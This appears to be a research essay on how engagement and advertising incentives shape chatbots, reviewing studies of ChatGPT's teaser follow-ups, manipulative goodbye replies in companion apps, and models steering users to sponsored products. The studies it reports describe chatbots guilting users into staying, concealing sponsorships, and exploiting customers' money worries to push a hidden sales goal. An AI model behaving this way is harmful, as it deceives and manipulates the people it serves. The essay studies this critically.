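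TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* recounts how its writer asked ChatGPT about heart valve replacement and got a good answer. ChatGPT then offered, among other things, to list famous people who had had the surgery, adding that there were "quite a few". He spent half an hour reading about celebrities and considered the time wasted. He then added a standing instruction for ChatGPT to end its answers cleanly, which reduced the suggestions but didn't eliminate them. In effect, he had set himself one of Allcott and colleagues' limits. But he also wrote that he didn't mind the habit too much, so even this example is mild.

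In mid-March OpenAI released a corrective update. TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business* reports that OpenAI said in the release notes that the update would reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update…* reports that some users said they had stopped using ChatGPT.

### Where the teasers came from

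Some people thought the model used cliffhangers because it had learned through reinforcement learning that they get replies. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* tested this explanation.

Without a system prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 models produced no teasers in 450 answers to "How can I rake my yard?", a question that had often produced them on the ChatGPT website. Eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also produced none in 864 answers to a varied set of everyday questions. An automated judge flagged three of these answers, but the researcher read them and found no teasers. On the website, the yard question still produced teasers on March 16 but not on March 17. Teasers also seemed to have appeared in several models at once. The researcher inferred that OpenAI had changed the system prompt, with unexpected results, and then quickly reversed the change.

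The zeros are strong evidence that the models don't produce teasers by themselves. If they did so even 1% of the time, 450 answers would contain none only about once in 90 attempts. The evidence that the system prompt caused the teasers is less direct, because the researcher didn't run the models with the prompt ChatGPT was using in early March. That test would come close to settling the matter. The claim that several models changed at once is based on when people began posting about it, which the researcher calls speculative. Two new models had also arrived at about that time, and similar training could have made both produce teasers.

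Training may have contributed in another way. Even without a system prompt, GPT-5.4 mini offered to do related work in 71% of its answers, compared with 19% for GPT-5.3 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a model already offers more this often, a slight change in the prompt may be enough to make it start teasing. The researcher allows for this possibility.

If the inference is right, a change to the system prompt was enough to make ChatGPT more insistent. The motive is less clear. Somebody at OpenAI would have written the instruction, but perhaps only to fix the "dead ends" that the company had just promised to reduce. MediaCat UK suggests that better retention would make ChatGPT, which had started running ads a month earlier, more attractive to advertisers. It also suggests that the hooks may have spread less deliberately, because people in tests had responded to them. OpenAI didn't answer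 MediaCat UK's request for comment.

One weakness of the advertising explanation is that most extra messages cost OpenAI more than they earn. A user who asks about celebrity heart surgery, for example, is unlikely to be shopping for a related product. The incentive to bring people back the next day is a better explanation, but it applies to subscribers too. To decide between these explanations, it would help to know the wording of the prompt, the metric the team was watching, and whether teasers were equally common on plans without ads.

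*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines "dark patterns", or manipulative design, in chatbots by their effect on users, whether or not a developer intended them. That definition is sensible for deciding what to fix. But the argument about engagement incentives is a claim about why companies act as they do, so it has to consider intent.

### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps offer characters to talk to as friends, partners or confidants, so a longer conversation is closer to being the product itself. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, said goodbye after four exchanges and recorded the reply, 200 times on each app.

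The researchers counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something interesting or ignored the user's goodbye. Their average of 37.4% covers only the five apps that sent such replies. The table also shows how the apps made money.

| App | Manipulative replies | Ads | Paid extras |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes | Yes |
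| Replika | 31.0% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, is the best evidence here that a company's aims matter. Advertising doesn't explain the differences among the other five, because apps with ads had both the highest and the lowest rates. Chai's position is especially surprising, since it is the company that openly selected its chatbot's replies for longer conversations. Perhaps clingy replies scored poorly because they put people off.

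The audit can't show that any company designed these replies. On several of the apps, users write the characters, and the researchers picked popular ones at random. A reply in which a jealous vampire blocks the door may be what the user who wrote the character intended.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies, after which they were free to leave immediately. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

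| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 70 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 74 |

The first hook, which is nearly the same as ChatGPT's teasers, was by far the most effective. The paper's headline figure is up to 14 times more engagement, but people stayed only about 80 seconds longer than after a neutral farewell. They stayed out of curiosity and didn't expect to enjoy the conversation any more than the control group did. After the more forceful replies, some people wrote back out of anger and many out of politeness. Among 250 people who continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters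 said again that they wanted to go.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook was as effective after five minutes of chat as after 15, so it doesn't depend on an emotional bond.

These findings cast doubt on the idea that competition protects users. People said they would abandon an app that begged them to stay or role-played grabbing them, but the hook that kept them longest didn't measurably increase their wish to quit. ChatGPT's users did object to a similar hook in March, probably because they saw it repeatedly, while the participants saw theirs only once. A company that used such a hook sparingly might avoid a backlash.

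The experiment shows that a single sentence can prolong a conversation without making it more enjoyable, but it isn't quite a test of compulsive use. The participants said goodbye because the researchers told them their time was up, and they may not have particularly wanted to leave. Eighty seconds is also far less than a night of lost sleep.

### Loneliness and dependence over time

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 981 people agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, some of whom work at OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

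In one study, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But the researchers didn't assign how much time people spent, so those who were already lonely or dependent may have chosen to chat more.

The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable, and less alarming. The engaging voice increased use to 6.2 minutes a day, from 4.4 with text. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with the engaging voice were slightly less lonely than those who typed (by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4) and less dependent (by 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5). Because these figures hold time constant, they exclude any harm from the extra minutes the voice encouraged. Discussing personal topics left people very slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than discussing topics they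 chose freely.

Participants as a whole became a little less lonely over the month and also socialized a little less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season could have caused both changes. It also included few heavy users. Participants averaged about five minutes of use a day, and the most active person averaged under 28. The study is good evidence that modest use of ChatGPT has little effect on most people in a month, but it reveals almost nothing about someone who talks to a companion chatbot for four hours every night.

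Interviews give a better idea of how such attachments develop. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) spent six months studying 18 Americans who already used chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with work or school tasks and moved on to personal matters without noticing. One realized this only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

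Several of the users Vecchione and colleagues interviewed kept using chatbots despite worrying about dependence or privacy, because they couldn't afford therapy or didn't want to burden their friends. One said they wished they had a person to talk to. This complicates the definition of compulsive use, because a person may dislike depending on a chatbot and still deliberately choose it over having nobody. Taking the chatbot away would make that person worse off, whereas a daily limit would help someone who was losing sleep because of it. Vecchione and colleagues describe chatbots as optimized for engagement, but interviews with users can't establish what developers optimized for.

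### Levers shared with trading apps

Chatbots can use several of the same levers as trading apps, though the evidence for each is uneven.

| Lever | In a trading app | In a chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variable rewards | A prize draw, or a share that suddenly jumps | An occasional brilliant or touching reply among ordinary ones |
| Alerts | A message that a share has moved | A companion that writes first |
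| Social cues | Lists of what other people are buying | A character that seems hurt when the user leaves |
| Unfinished tasks | A virtual present still to be opened | A teaser about something left unsaid |

The strongest evidence on trading apps concerns rewards, since nearly worthless points increased trading in Ontario. The goodbye experiments provide the strongest evidence on chatbots, which concerns unfinished tasks and social cues. The studies of companions and ChatGPT described here didn't test alerts or variable rewards separately, so the effect of these features in chatbots is a guess based on other products.

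The social cues also differ, since a trading app shows users what a crowd is doing, while a chatbot can play someone who would mind if the user left. Many of De Freitas and colleagues' participants replied politely to chatbot messages begging them to stay, and one offered to come back after eight that evening.

A chatbot can generate a hook that nobody wrote and tailor it to what the user has just asked about, such as a haircut or a heart valve. In a trading app, by contrast, someone has to decide to add a feature like confetti. Hooks that a chatbot generates are therefore harder to find by inspecting the product, and they are weaker evidence of the company's intentions.

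### Long sessions that help, and long sessions that cost

Defenders of chatbots can fairly argue that many long sessions are useful. Someone who spends three hours preparing for a job interview has no reason to regret it, and a follow-up question from the chatbot may remind them to ask about the salary. Session length alone is therefore not evidence of harm or benefit. Critics and companies that cite it also need to know whether users would have chosen the session beforehand, or are glad of it the next day.

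The other reply is that long sessions cost the provider money. According to figures cited by Fang and colleagues, Character.AI, where users chat with fictional characters, handled 20,000 queries a second, a fifth of Google Search's volume, and people spent about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT. At 20,000 queries a second, even a hundredth of a cent per reply would cost about $63 million a year.

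Character.AI, which earned money mainly from subscriptions and other payments by users, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), its court filings describe "a large and engaged user base" but attribute its inability to generate enough cash to high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company had made its product worse and was still spending more cash than it took in.

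Character.AI attributed its bankruptcy to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform, as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports. The bankruptcy doesn't settle these allegations. The filings also don't separate the cost of computing from the cost of the lawsuits, so the case can't show that long conversations alone ruined the company.

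Character.AI shows that a company can hold people's attention on an enormous scale without being able to cover the cost. This counts against the argument that chatbots must be designed for long sessions because long sessions are profitable. But the cost didn't protect its users in the meantime. The platform was active for four years before the filing, and a company with investors' money can build an audience long before it finds out whether that audience will ever cover its costs.

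## Persuasion on behalf of advertisers

Even in a two-minute conversation, a chatbot can act against someone's interests through commercial persuasion, by steering them toward a product because the seller has paid.

### Advice, advertising and persuasion

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a two-person tent for a wet week in Wales, and the maker of Tent B has paid the chatbot's developer. The chatbot is giving information if it mentions that Tent B weighs 2.4 kilograms, and its recommendation of Tent B is honest if it would have made it without the payment. A labeled ad for Tent B tries to persuade, but the user can see that it comes from the seller and discount it. Commercial persuasion begins when the chatbot favors Tent B because of the payment while appearing to give impartial advice.

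A payment alone doesn't make a recommendation dishonest, since Tent B may be the best tent. What matters is how the advice would have differed without the money. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* expresses this as a difference between two probabilities:

commercial influence = (chance that the product is recommended or chosen, with the payment) − (the same chance without it)

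If a chatbot would recommend Tent B to 20 people in 100 without the advertiser's payment and to 60 with it, the payment's influence is 40 percentage points. A researcher can work this out by collecting many answers, which a user who sees only one can't do.

Some forms of influence are much easier to see than others.

| Form | Example | What the user can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ad beside the answer | The chatbot recommends Tent A, and a labeled box underneath shows Tent B | The ad and who paid for it |
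| A sponsored item first in a list | Tent B heads a list of five tents, all described neutrally | The order, but not the reason for it unless there is a label |
| Slanted wording | The chatbot calls Tent B "superb in heavy rain" and warns that Tent A "can be fiddly" | Advice that looks like any other |
| Influence built into the model | Training has made the model favor Tent B's maker whenever someone mentions camping | Nothing unusual, and no instruction exists for an auditor to find |

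Slanted wording is hard to challenge because every sentence can be true. Some products fall between showing separate ads and slanting the chatbot's answers. Microsoft's Copilot keeps its ads separate but introduces them with an "ad voice" that explains how they relate to the conversation, so the chatbot has begun to make the seller's case. Perplexity, an AI search service, reportedly used to sell sponsored follow-up questions, which influence what the user asks next.

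### Steering readers toward a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495 real titles. The researchers made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so people choosing without influence would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four used a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models and showed its suggestions in a row. In the first chatbot group, sponsored books simply came first in the row. In the other three, the chatbot was instructed to persuade people to choose them. One of these three groups also saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels, while in another the chatbot was instructed to hide what it was doing.

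Afterward, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
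| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and conceals it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placing sponsored books first in the chatbot's results had little effect on its own. With that chatbot, 26.8% of readers chose a sponsored book, which was above the 20% expected by chance, but the difference from search was not statistically significant. Telling the chatbot to persuade readers raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. The five models were about equally persuasive.

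The labels may have helped a little. The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with labels, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the margin of error runs from no effect to a drop of about 12 points. The labeled and unlabeled versions also ran a few weeks apart. The experiment does show that labels don't solve the problem, since more than half of the people who saw one still chose a sponsored book.

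When the chatbot concealed its attempts to persuade, it was less persuasive, and 14.6% of people noticed any bias, compared with 22.3% when it persuaded openly. Judging by the detection scores, roughly one person in ten suspected bias even when the chatbot described every book neutrally, so concealment removed most of the suspicion above that level.

The chatbot's most effective tactics seem to have been ways of underselling the other books. It was much more likely to add warnings to them or give them a flat description, and it wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book. Outright false claims were rare. A fact-checker would therefore have found little to correct. (The researchers didn't assign the tactics, so some conversations may have invited both more warnings and more sponsored choices.)

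Salvi and colleagues measured how much people valued their choice by letting them swap the book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. In each of the three persuasion groups, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or about one in seven of those who had first kept it. The share fell by 3.2 points with chatbot placement and barely changed with search.

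The researchers see the similar rates before the debriefing as a sign that the chatbot had really convinced people. I find this unconvincing, because about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book, even though the books cost $7.40 on average. Most of them can't have cared much which book they had picked. The sponsored books were also chosen at random from those that matched the request, so a participant who was persuaded to pick one probably got a book that suited them about as well. The experiment is strong evidence that chatbots can steer people, but weak evidence that this hurts them. The harm would be greater with something expensive, or with a product that sponsors pay to promote because it sells badly on its merits.

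### Which version resembles ChatGPT?

None of the five versions quite matches ChatGPT's ads, which a separate system selects. The closest is the chatbot that put sponsored books first, but it mixed them with its own suggestions and didn't label them. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found ads on 25.94% of 50,006 commercial prompts. Every ad appeared below the answer and contained a single offer. OpenAI says ads don't influence the answers.

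The 61.2% figure is therefore a better guide to what OpenAI would give up by keeping its promise than to what ChatGPT's ads do today. If the eBook results carried over to other products, users would choose sponsored products more than twice as often when a chatbot argued for them as when it only placed them first. That gives OpenAI a strong incentive to break the promise, and the incentive grows with the share of its revenue that comes from ads.

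Some outside evidence fits OpenAI's account. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports that ChatGPT cited the advertiser as a source in only 3.63% of the answers that carried its ad, compared with 11.53% in Google's AI Mode. About one ad in seven had nothing to do with the prompt, which suggests the system is not yet good at selling. But the 3.63% is hard to interpret without knowing how often ChatGPT would have cited the same companies if they hadn't advertised. Counting citations also wouldn't detect wording slanted in an advertiser's favor.

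Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an August 2026 audit by Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa, who used 91 simulated accounts to collect 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Researchers could look for slant directly by using similar accounts to ask the same shopping questions on plans with and without ads, then comparing the answers.

### Ads inside the answer

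*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of putting ads inside a chatbot's answers. The researchers built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT. It guessed each user's interests from the conversation and worked a relevant product into its replies. The 179 participants used a version with no ads, unlabeled ads or ads with a disclosure.

Even with the disclosure, 49% of people noticed no ads. Many noticed that the chatbot had mentioned a product but didn't think of it as advertising, perhaps because a person who asks for travel ideas expects to hear about places and companies. Participants rated the answers with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than the answers with no ads. Once they learned about the advertising, they called it manipulative and intrusive.

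These ratings are a problem for any company that relies on user approval to catch bad behaviour. An A/B test of hidden ads could show both happier users and higher revenue, and the company would learn about the loss of trust only if somebody exposed the practice. However, the sample was small, and named products may have made the answers seem more specific, so it isn't clear that people would still prefer hidden ads after months of use.

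An ad's position also matters, and labels change which position people like best. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), annotators made 18,576 judgments about 258 conversations, comparing versions of the same answer with the same ad at the front, early in the text, late in the text or at the end. The scores below show each position's share of people's preferences, so a position no better or worse than the others would score 0.25.

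| Position and label | Overall preference | Likelihood of a click |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late in the text, unlabeled | 0.352 | 0.199 |
| At the end, unlabeled | 0.281 | 0.325 |
| At the end, labeled | 0.364 | 0.369 |

When the ad had no label, annotators liked it best blended into the answer, but said they would be more likely to click on it if it came at the end. When it was labeled, they rated the end placement best on both measures. Labeling therefore removed a conflict between what users preferred and what advertisers wanted, and the preferred format was roughly the one ChatGPT uses. However, the annotators weren't offered an answer without an ad, so their ratings don't show whether they wanted an ad at all.

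### Does the model side with the sponsor?

The eBook chatbot was explicitly instructed to persuade, but *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models more freedom. In its main experiments, a model worked as a flight-booking assistant for a company that earned a commission from certain airlines. The system prompt suggested favoring those airlines but didn't require it, and the sponsored flights cost nearly twice as much as the alternatives.

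The researchers identified seven ways the interests of the user and the company can conflict. Some tests did not cover all 23 models.

| Conflict | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Recommending a dearer sponsored flight over a cheaper one | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
| Suggesting a sponsored flight to someone who has asked to book another | Every model did so at times, GPT-5.1 in 88% of cases |
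| Describing the sponsored flight more favorably | Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 96% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 almost never |
| Not disclosing the sponsorship | 65% of cases on average |
| Leaving out an unflattering price | 21% of cases on average |
| Promoting a paid study service to someone with a math problem | Every model solved the problem, but most also promoted the service |
| Promoting payday loans to someone in financial trouble | 9 of 10 models did so at least 60% of the time |

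In the first test, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the expensive flight 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. But no model did well on everything. When Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a sponsored flight, it almost always failed to disclose the sponsorship.

The payday loan result is the most troubling, because the system prompt's instruction was to promote the lenders only when "necessary for the user's benefit", and a very expensive short-term loan rarely meets that condition. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never suggested one, so a model can evidently follow a commercial instruction in general and still refuse to apply it where it would do harm.

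On average, models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64.1%) than to those who seemed poor (48.6%). The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 but only 2 for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since an extra $300 matters less to a surgeon than to a cleaner, but the surgeon also asked for a recommendation and gains nothing from paying double.

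To separate these motives, Wu and colleagues varied the commission from 1% to 20% and the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000. They then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

chance of recommending the sponsored flight = σ(*α* + *β* × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) / wealth + *γ* × commission rate × sponsored fare)

Here σ converts any number into a probability. The first term, *α*, is the model's general lean toward the sponsor. A higher *β* means the model gives more weight to how much the extra cost matters to this user, and a higher *γ* means it gives more weight to how much the company earns.

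Almost all the models had a moderate or strong general lean toward the sponsor. Most also took account of the user's wealth, but they responded much less consistently to the size of the commission. The models therefore don't seem to have been pursuing the company's profit. They were acting on a suggestion, and a sponsor that paid 1% could often expect much the same treatment as one that paid 20%. (Models that nearly always favored the sponsor had little room to do so more, which may hide some sensitivity to the commission.)

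The study measures how susceptible the models were to a commercial suggestion. It doesn't show that any company gives its chatbot such a suggestion, and ChatGPT's ads work differently. The finding still matters because a company could add one in a few words, without retraining the model. Removing its effect may be harder. Most models favored the user more when told to consider only the user's interests, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

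*Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a follow-up with 12 models, found that users could defeat the sponsored recommendation with a short request for a table. A table puts the two fares next to each other, which makes the difference hard to miss. This works only for people who already suspect they need it, and it would help less with a choice between two therapists, where price isn't the main concern.

In a later experiment that included newer models, Jiang, Li and colleagues (*The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, 2026) gave 15 models a hidden sales goal in 540 everyday situations. The goal was always to promote an option that the model would not have recommended by itself. In one situation, an airline customer who was short of money had to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund every time until the airline's instructions told it to promote the voucher. It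 then cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money worries to do it. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies, while GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, did so in 66.9% when the instruction was direct. Developers can evidently train a model to resist such instructions, although the newest Gemini model tested was among the most exploitative.

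The airline in this example was selling its own voucher, so no third party paid for the advice. Customers may expect an airline's assistant to promote the airline's own offers, as a salesperson in a shop would. They have less reason to expect this from a general chatbot, so the same behaviour there would be a more serious breach of trust. Jiang and colleagues measured only what the models wrote, not whether any customer took the voucher.

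### Persuasion outside the shop

There is now little doubt that AI can persuade people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI changed people's political views more than champion debaters did. They also let people donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to AI gave an average of about 21 pence more, and those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. But AI's power to persuade depends on the conversation taking place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had a chatbot quietly argue against users' opinions on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support had moved by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points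 for one openly persuasive conversation, and 40% of the users had never encountered the argument.

Shopping removes much of that obstacle. A chatbot has to wait for someone to bring up basic income, but a person who asks which tent to buy has already started the conversation the advertiser wants and is about to decide. The effect also has to last only until the customer pays. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's effect on political views fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, which would be a problem for a political campaign but not for a company selling tents.

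### A short session can earn more than a long one

Advertising may reward persuasion more than engagement. In the earlier hypothetical shopping question, an answer costs half a cent, an ad appears half the time and a click earns $2. Suppose a persuasive answer doubles the share of people who click, from 1% to 2%. That is slightly less than the effect persuasion had on choices in the eBook experiment.

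| Hypothetical session | Ad revenue | Computing cost | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shopping question | 1 cent | 0.5 cents | 0.5 cents |
| One shopping question with a persuasive answer | 2 cents | 0.5 cents | 1.5 cents |
| Three shopping questions | 3 cents | 1.5 cents | 1.5 cents |
| One shopping question, then 20 messages of ordinary chat | 1 cent | 10.5 cents | −9.5 cents |

Persuasion triples the profit without adding any messages. To earn as much from engagement, the company would need the user to ask three shopping questions instead of one. A click also tends to end the session, because it sends the user to a shop.

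Session length is a poor test of whether advertising has biased a chatbot's advice, because a short visit may mean either that the chatbot answered the question well or that it persuaded the user to buy an advertised product. A limit on daily use could help people who chat late into the night, but it wouldn't stop a chatbot from steering a user to an unsuitable tent in a two-minute conversation.

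Persuasion can reduce engagement. Users of the stealth chatbot were slightly more likely than other users to think their chatbot was biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues point to this as a commercial cost of manipulation. That cost would be larger for a company that relies on subscription renewals than for one that expects to earn most of its money from a few purchases.

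Engagement and persuasion can also support each other. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year may trust its advice about a mattress, and the chatbot will have a lot of information about how they sleep. There is little evidence on this so far. People who trusted the stealth chatbot from the start seemed to be more easily persuaded, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they had used it for only a month.

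Persuasion also doesn't have to take long. In the experiments on political views, AI lost its advantage over the debaters when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length, even though its conversations had as many turns as before. Its advantage had come from making more claims in each reply. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, so a company that rewarded its chatbot only for sales would have little reason to keep it truthful.

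Advertising revenue can also rise while users accomplish less. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) reports a search-advertising experiment that varied the number of ad slots. Compared with the usual number, the largest number raised revenue per user by 43% but reduced total conversions (completed actions such as purchases, from both ads and ordinary results).

### Sellers and trading firms

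A chatbot that recommends the highest-paying seller is like a broker that sends orders to the highest-paying trading firm. In both cases, someone else pays the intermediary the user relies on. As with brokers, fixing this conflict would leave any incentive to increase use in place, so a chatbot could give impartial product advice and still be hard to stop using.

Robinhood's routing software suggests a form of persuasion that would be easy to defend. The software looked for the best prices, but only among firms that had agreed to Robinhood's rates. A chatbot could similarly make an honest choice of the best tent, but only from a list of paying sellers. An audit of its wording would find no slant, yet the user would miss the best tent if it wasn't on the list.

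The chatbot has more influence over the outcome than the broker does, because someone who asks a chatbot for advice hasn't yet decided what to buy. A broker's customer usually has, so a bad choice of trading firm costs a fraction of a cent per share. In the flight experiment, following the sponsored recommendation nearly doubled the ticket price.

The loss is also harder to measure, because most advice can't be checked against a public benchmark like a share's quoted price. Flights to the same place on the same day come close to having one, which may be why they are a convenient test. But two honest advisers might disagree about tents, mattresses or therapists.

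## Rules and company promises meant to protect users

Brokers and chatbot companies face several of the same remedies. Each attacks the incentive argument at a different step.

| Remedy | Step it attacks | In brokerage | For chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | 4, by helping users protect themselves | US brokers must report payments for orders | OpenAI labels its ads |
| A duty to act in the customer's interest | 3 | Best execution, and wider duties when a broker gives advice | Proposals only |
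| A ban on the payment | 1 and 2 | In force in the UK and EU, but not the US | Anthropic's voluntary pledge to carry no ads |
| Limits on features | 3 | Robinhood's settlement with Massachusetts | California's law on companion chatbots |
| Outside audits | 3, by exposing what firms do | Regulators can examine brokers' records | Proposals, and a subpoena from a coalition of states |

### Disclosure

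Disclosure leaves the payment in place and relies on users to protect themselves once they know about it. Robinhood published the required reports on the payments it received the whole time its customers were getting worse prices. The reports showed Robinhood's income from orders, but customers needed to know what price another broker would have got them. In 2024 the SEC adopted a rule requiring large brokers to publish figures on the prices their customers get, though it later postponed compliance until August 2026.

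Labels on a chatbot's ads have a similar limitation. Users can see who paid, but not what the chatbot would have recommended without the money, and more than half the readers in the eBook experiment chose a sponsored book despite the labels. Labels are more useful on ads in a separate box, which users can ignore. They don't address sycophancy or compulsive use, because there is no sponsor to disclose when a chatbot flatters a user.

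### A duty to put the customer first

Robinhood already had a duty of best execution when it negotiated its deals with trading firms. The $65 million penalty was nearly twice the customer losses the SEC calculated, but it came four years after the negotiations began.

Best execution covers how a broker fills an order, not whether the customer should have placed it. A separate federal rule, Regulation Best Interest, requires brokers to take care over what they recommend, including how often a customer trades. The law professor James Tierney, who explained the gap between the two rules to an SEC advisory committee, argued in *Ensuring Digital Engagement Practices Responsibly Expand Investment Opportunities* (2023) that many features of trading apps may not count as recommendations, so Regulation Best Interest may not cover them. He was less worried about confetti than about software that learns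 which prompts get a particular customer to trade and then sends more of them.

A month later, the SEC proposed a rule that would have closed much of this gap. It covered software that predicts or guides investors' behaviour, even if the software makes no recommendations. Brokers and advisers would have had to eliminate or neutralize any conflict that put their own interests ahead of investors'. The industry objected that the rule was so broad it could cover ordinary spreadsheets. In June 2025, the SEC withdrew it, along with a proposed best-execution rule. Brokers still have an older best-execution duty, which is enforced by FINRA, the industry's self-regulator.

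Massachusetts has gone further than the federal government. Since 2020 it has required brokers to act as fiduciaries, putting the customer's interests ahead of their own, when they give advice or recommend an investment. The state's highest court upheld the rule after Robinhood challenged it, and it remains in force, but it too applies only when a broker gives advice. The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, is broader. It requires financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, and it applies to the design of an app as well as to advice.

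According to Erickson (2026), no such duty applies to chatbots. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* proposes one for the companies that design and run them. A company that took money from payday lenders would have to disclose this when a user asked its chatbot about small-business loans, and the chatbot might decline to answer if the conflict of interest were serious. Companies could still try to increase engagement, but not in ways that harmed users' well-being, whether their services were funded by subscriptions or ads.

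Erickson argues that companies design chatbots to act as advisers and build relationships with their users, in response to the objection that chatbots are tools, and nobody expects loyalty from a hammer. The argument seems right for someone who has discussed their marriage with a chatbot for a year, but less so for someone who uses one to convert ounces to grams.

Deciding what loyalty requires is harder. If someone asks a chatbot for the best vape, refusing is overbearing, but answering without mentioning the risks may be careless. Erickson would allow the answer with a warning, but accepts that such cases need judgment. Courts could probably agree that a chatbot shouldn't promote an expensive loan to someone in financial trouble because the lender paid for the promotion. They would find it much harder to decide whether a chatbot should have told someone to apologize to their partner. The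 duty would therefore limit commercial persuasion more than sycophancy.

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised another objection in 2019 to similar proposals for social media companies. Executives owe duties to shareholders, so a company that lives on advertising would have to be loyal to both its shareholders and its users, who want different things. Lawyers also want to make money, but their clients usually pay them, which makes it easier to be loyal.

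### Banning the payment

Banning third-party payments removes the reward for each extra order or ad. The UK's ban on payment for order flow seems to have improved prices. *Payment for Order Flow in the United Kingdom* (2016), Sviatoslav Rosov's study for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, found that the share of small trades filled at the best quoted price rose from 65% to more than 90% between 2010 and 2014. The regulator clarified its rules in 2012. The study had no comparison group, so other market changes may explain part of the rise.

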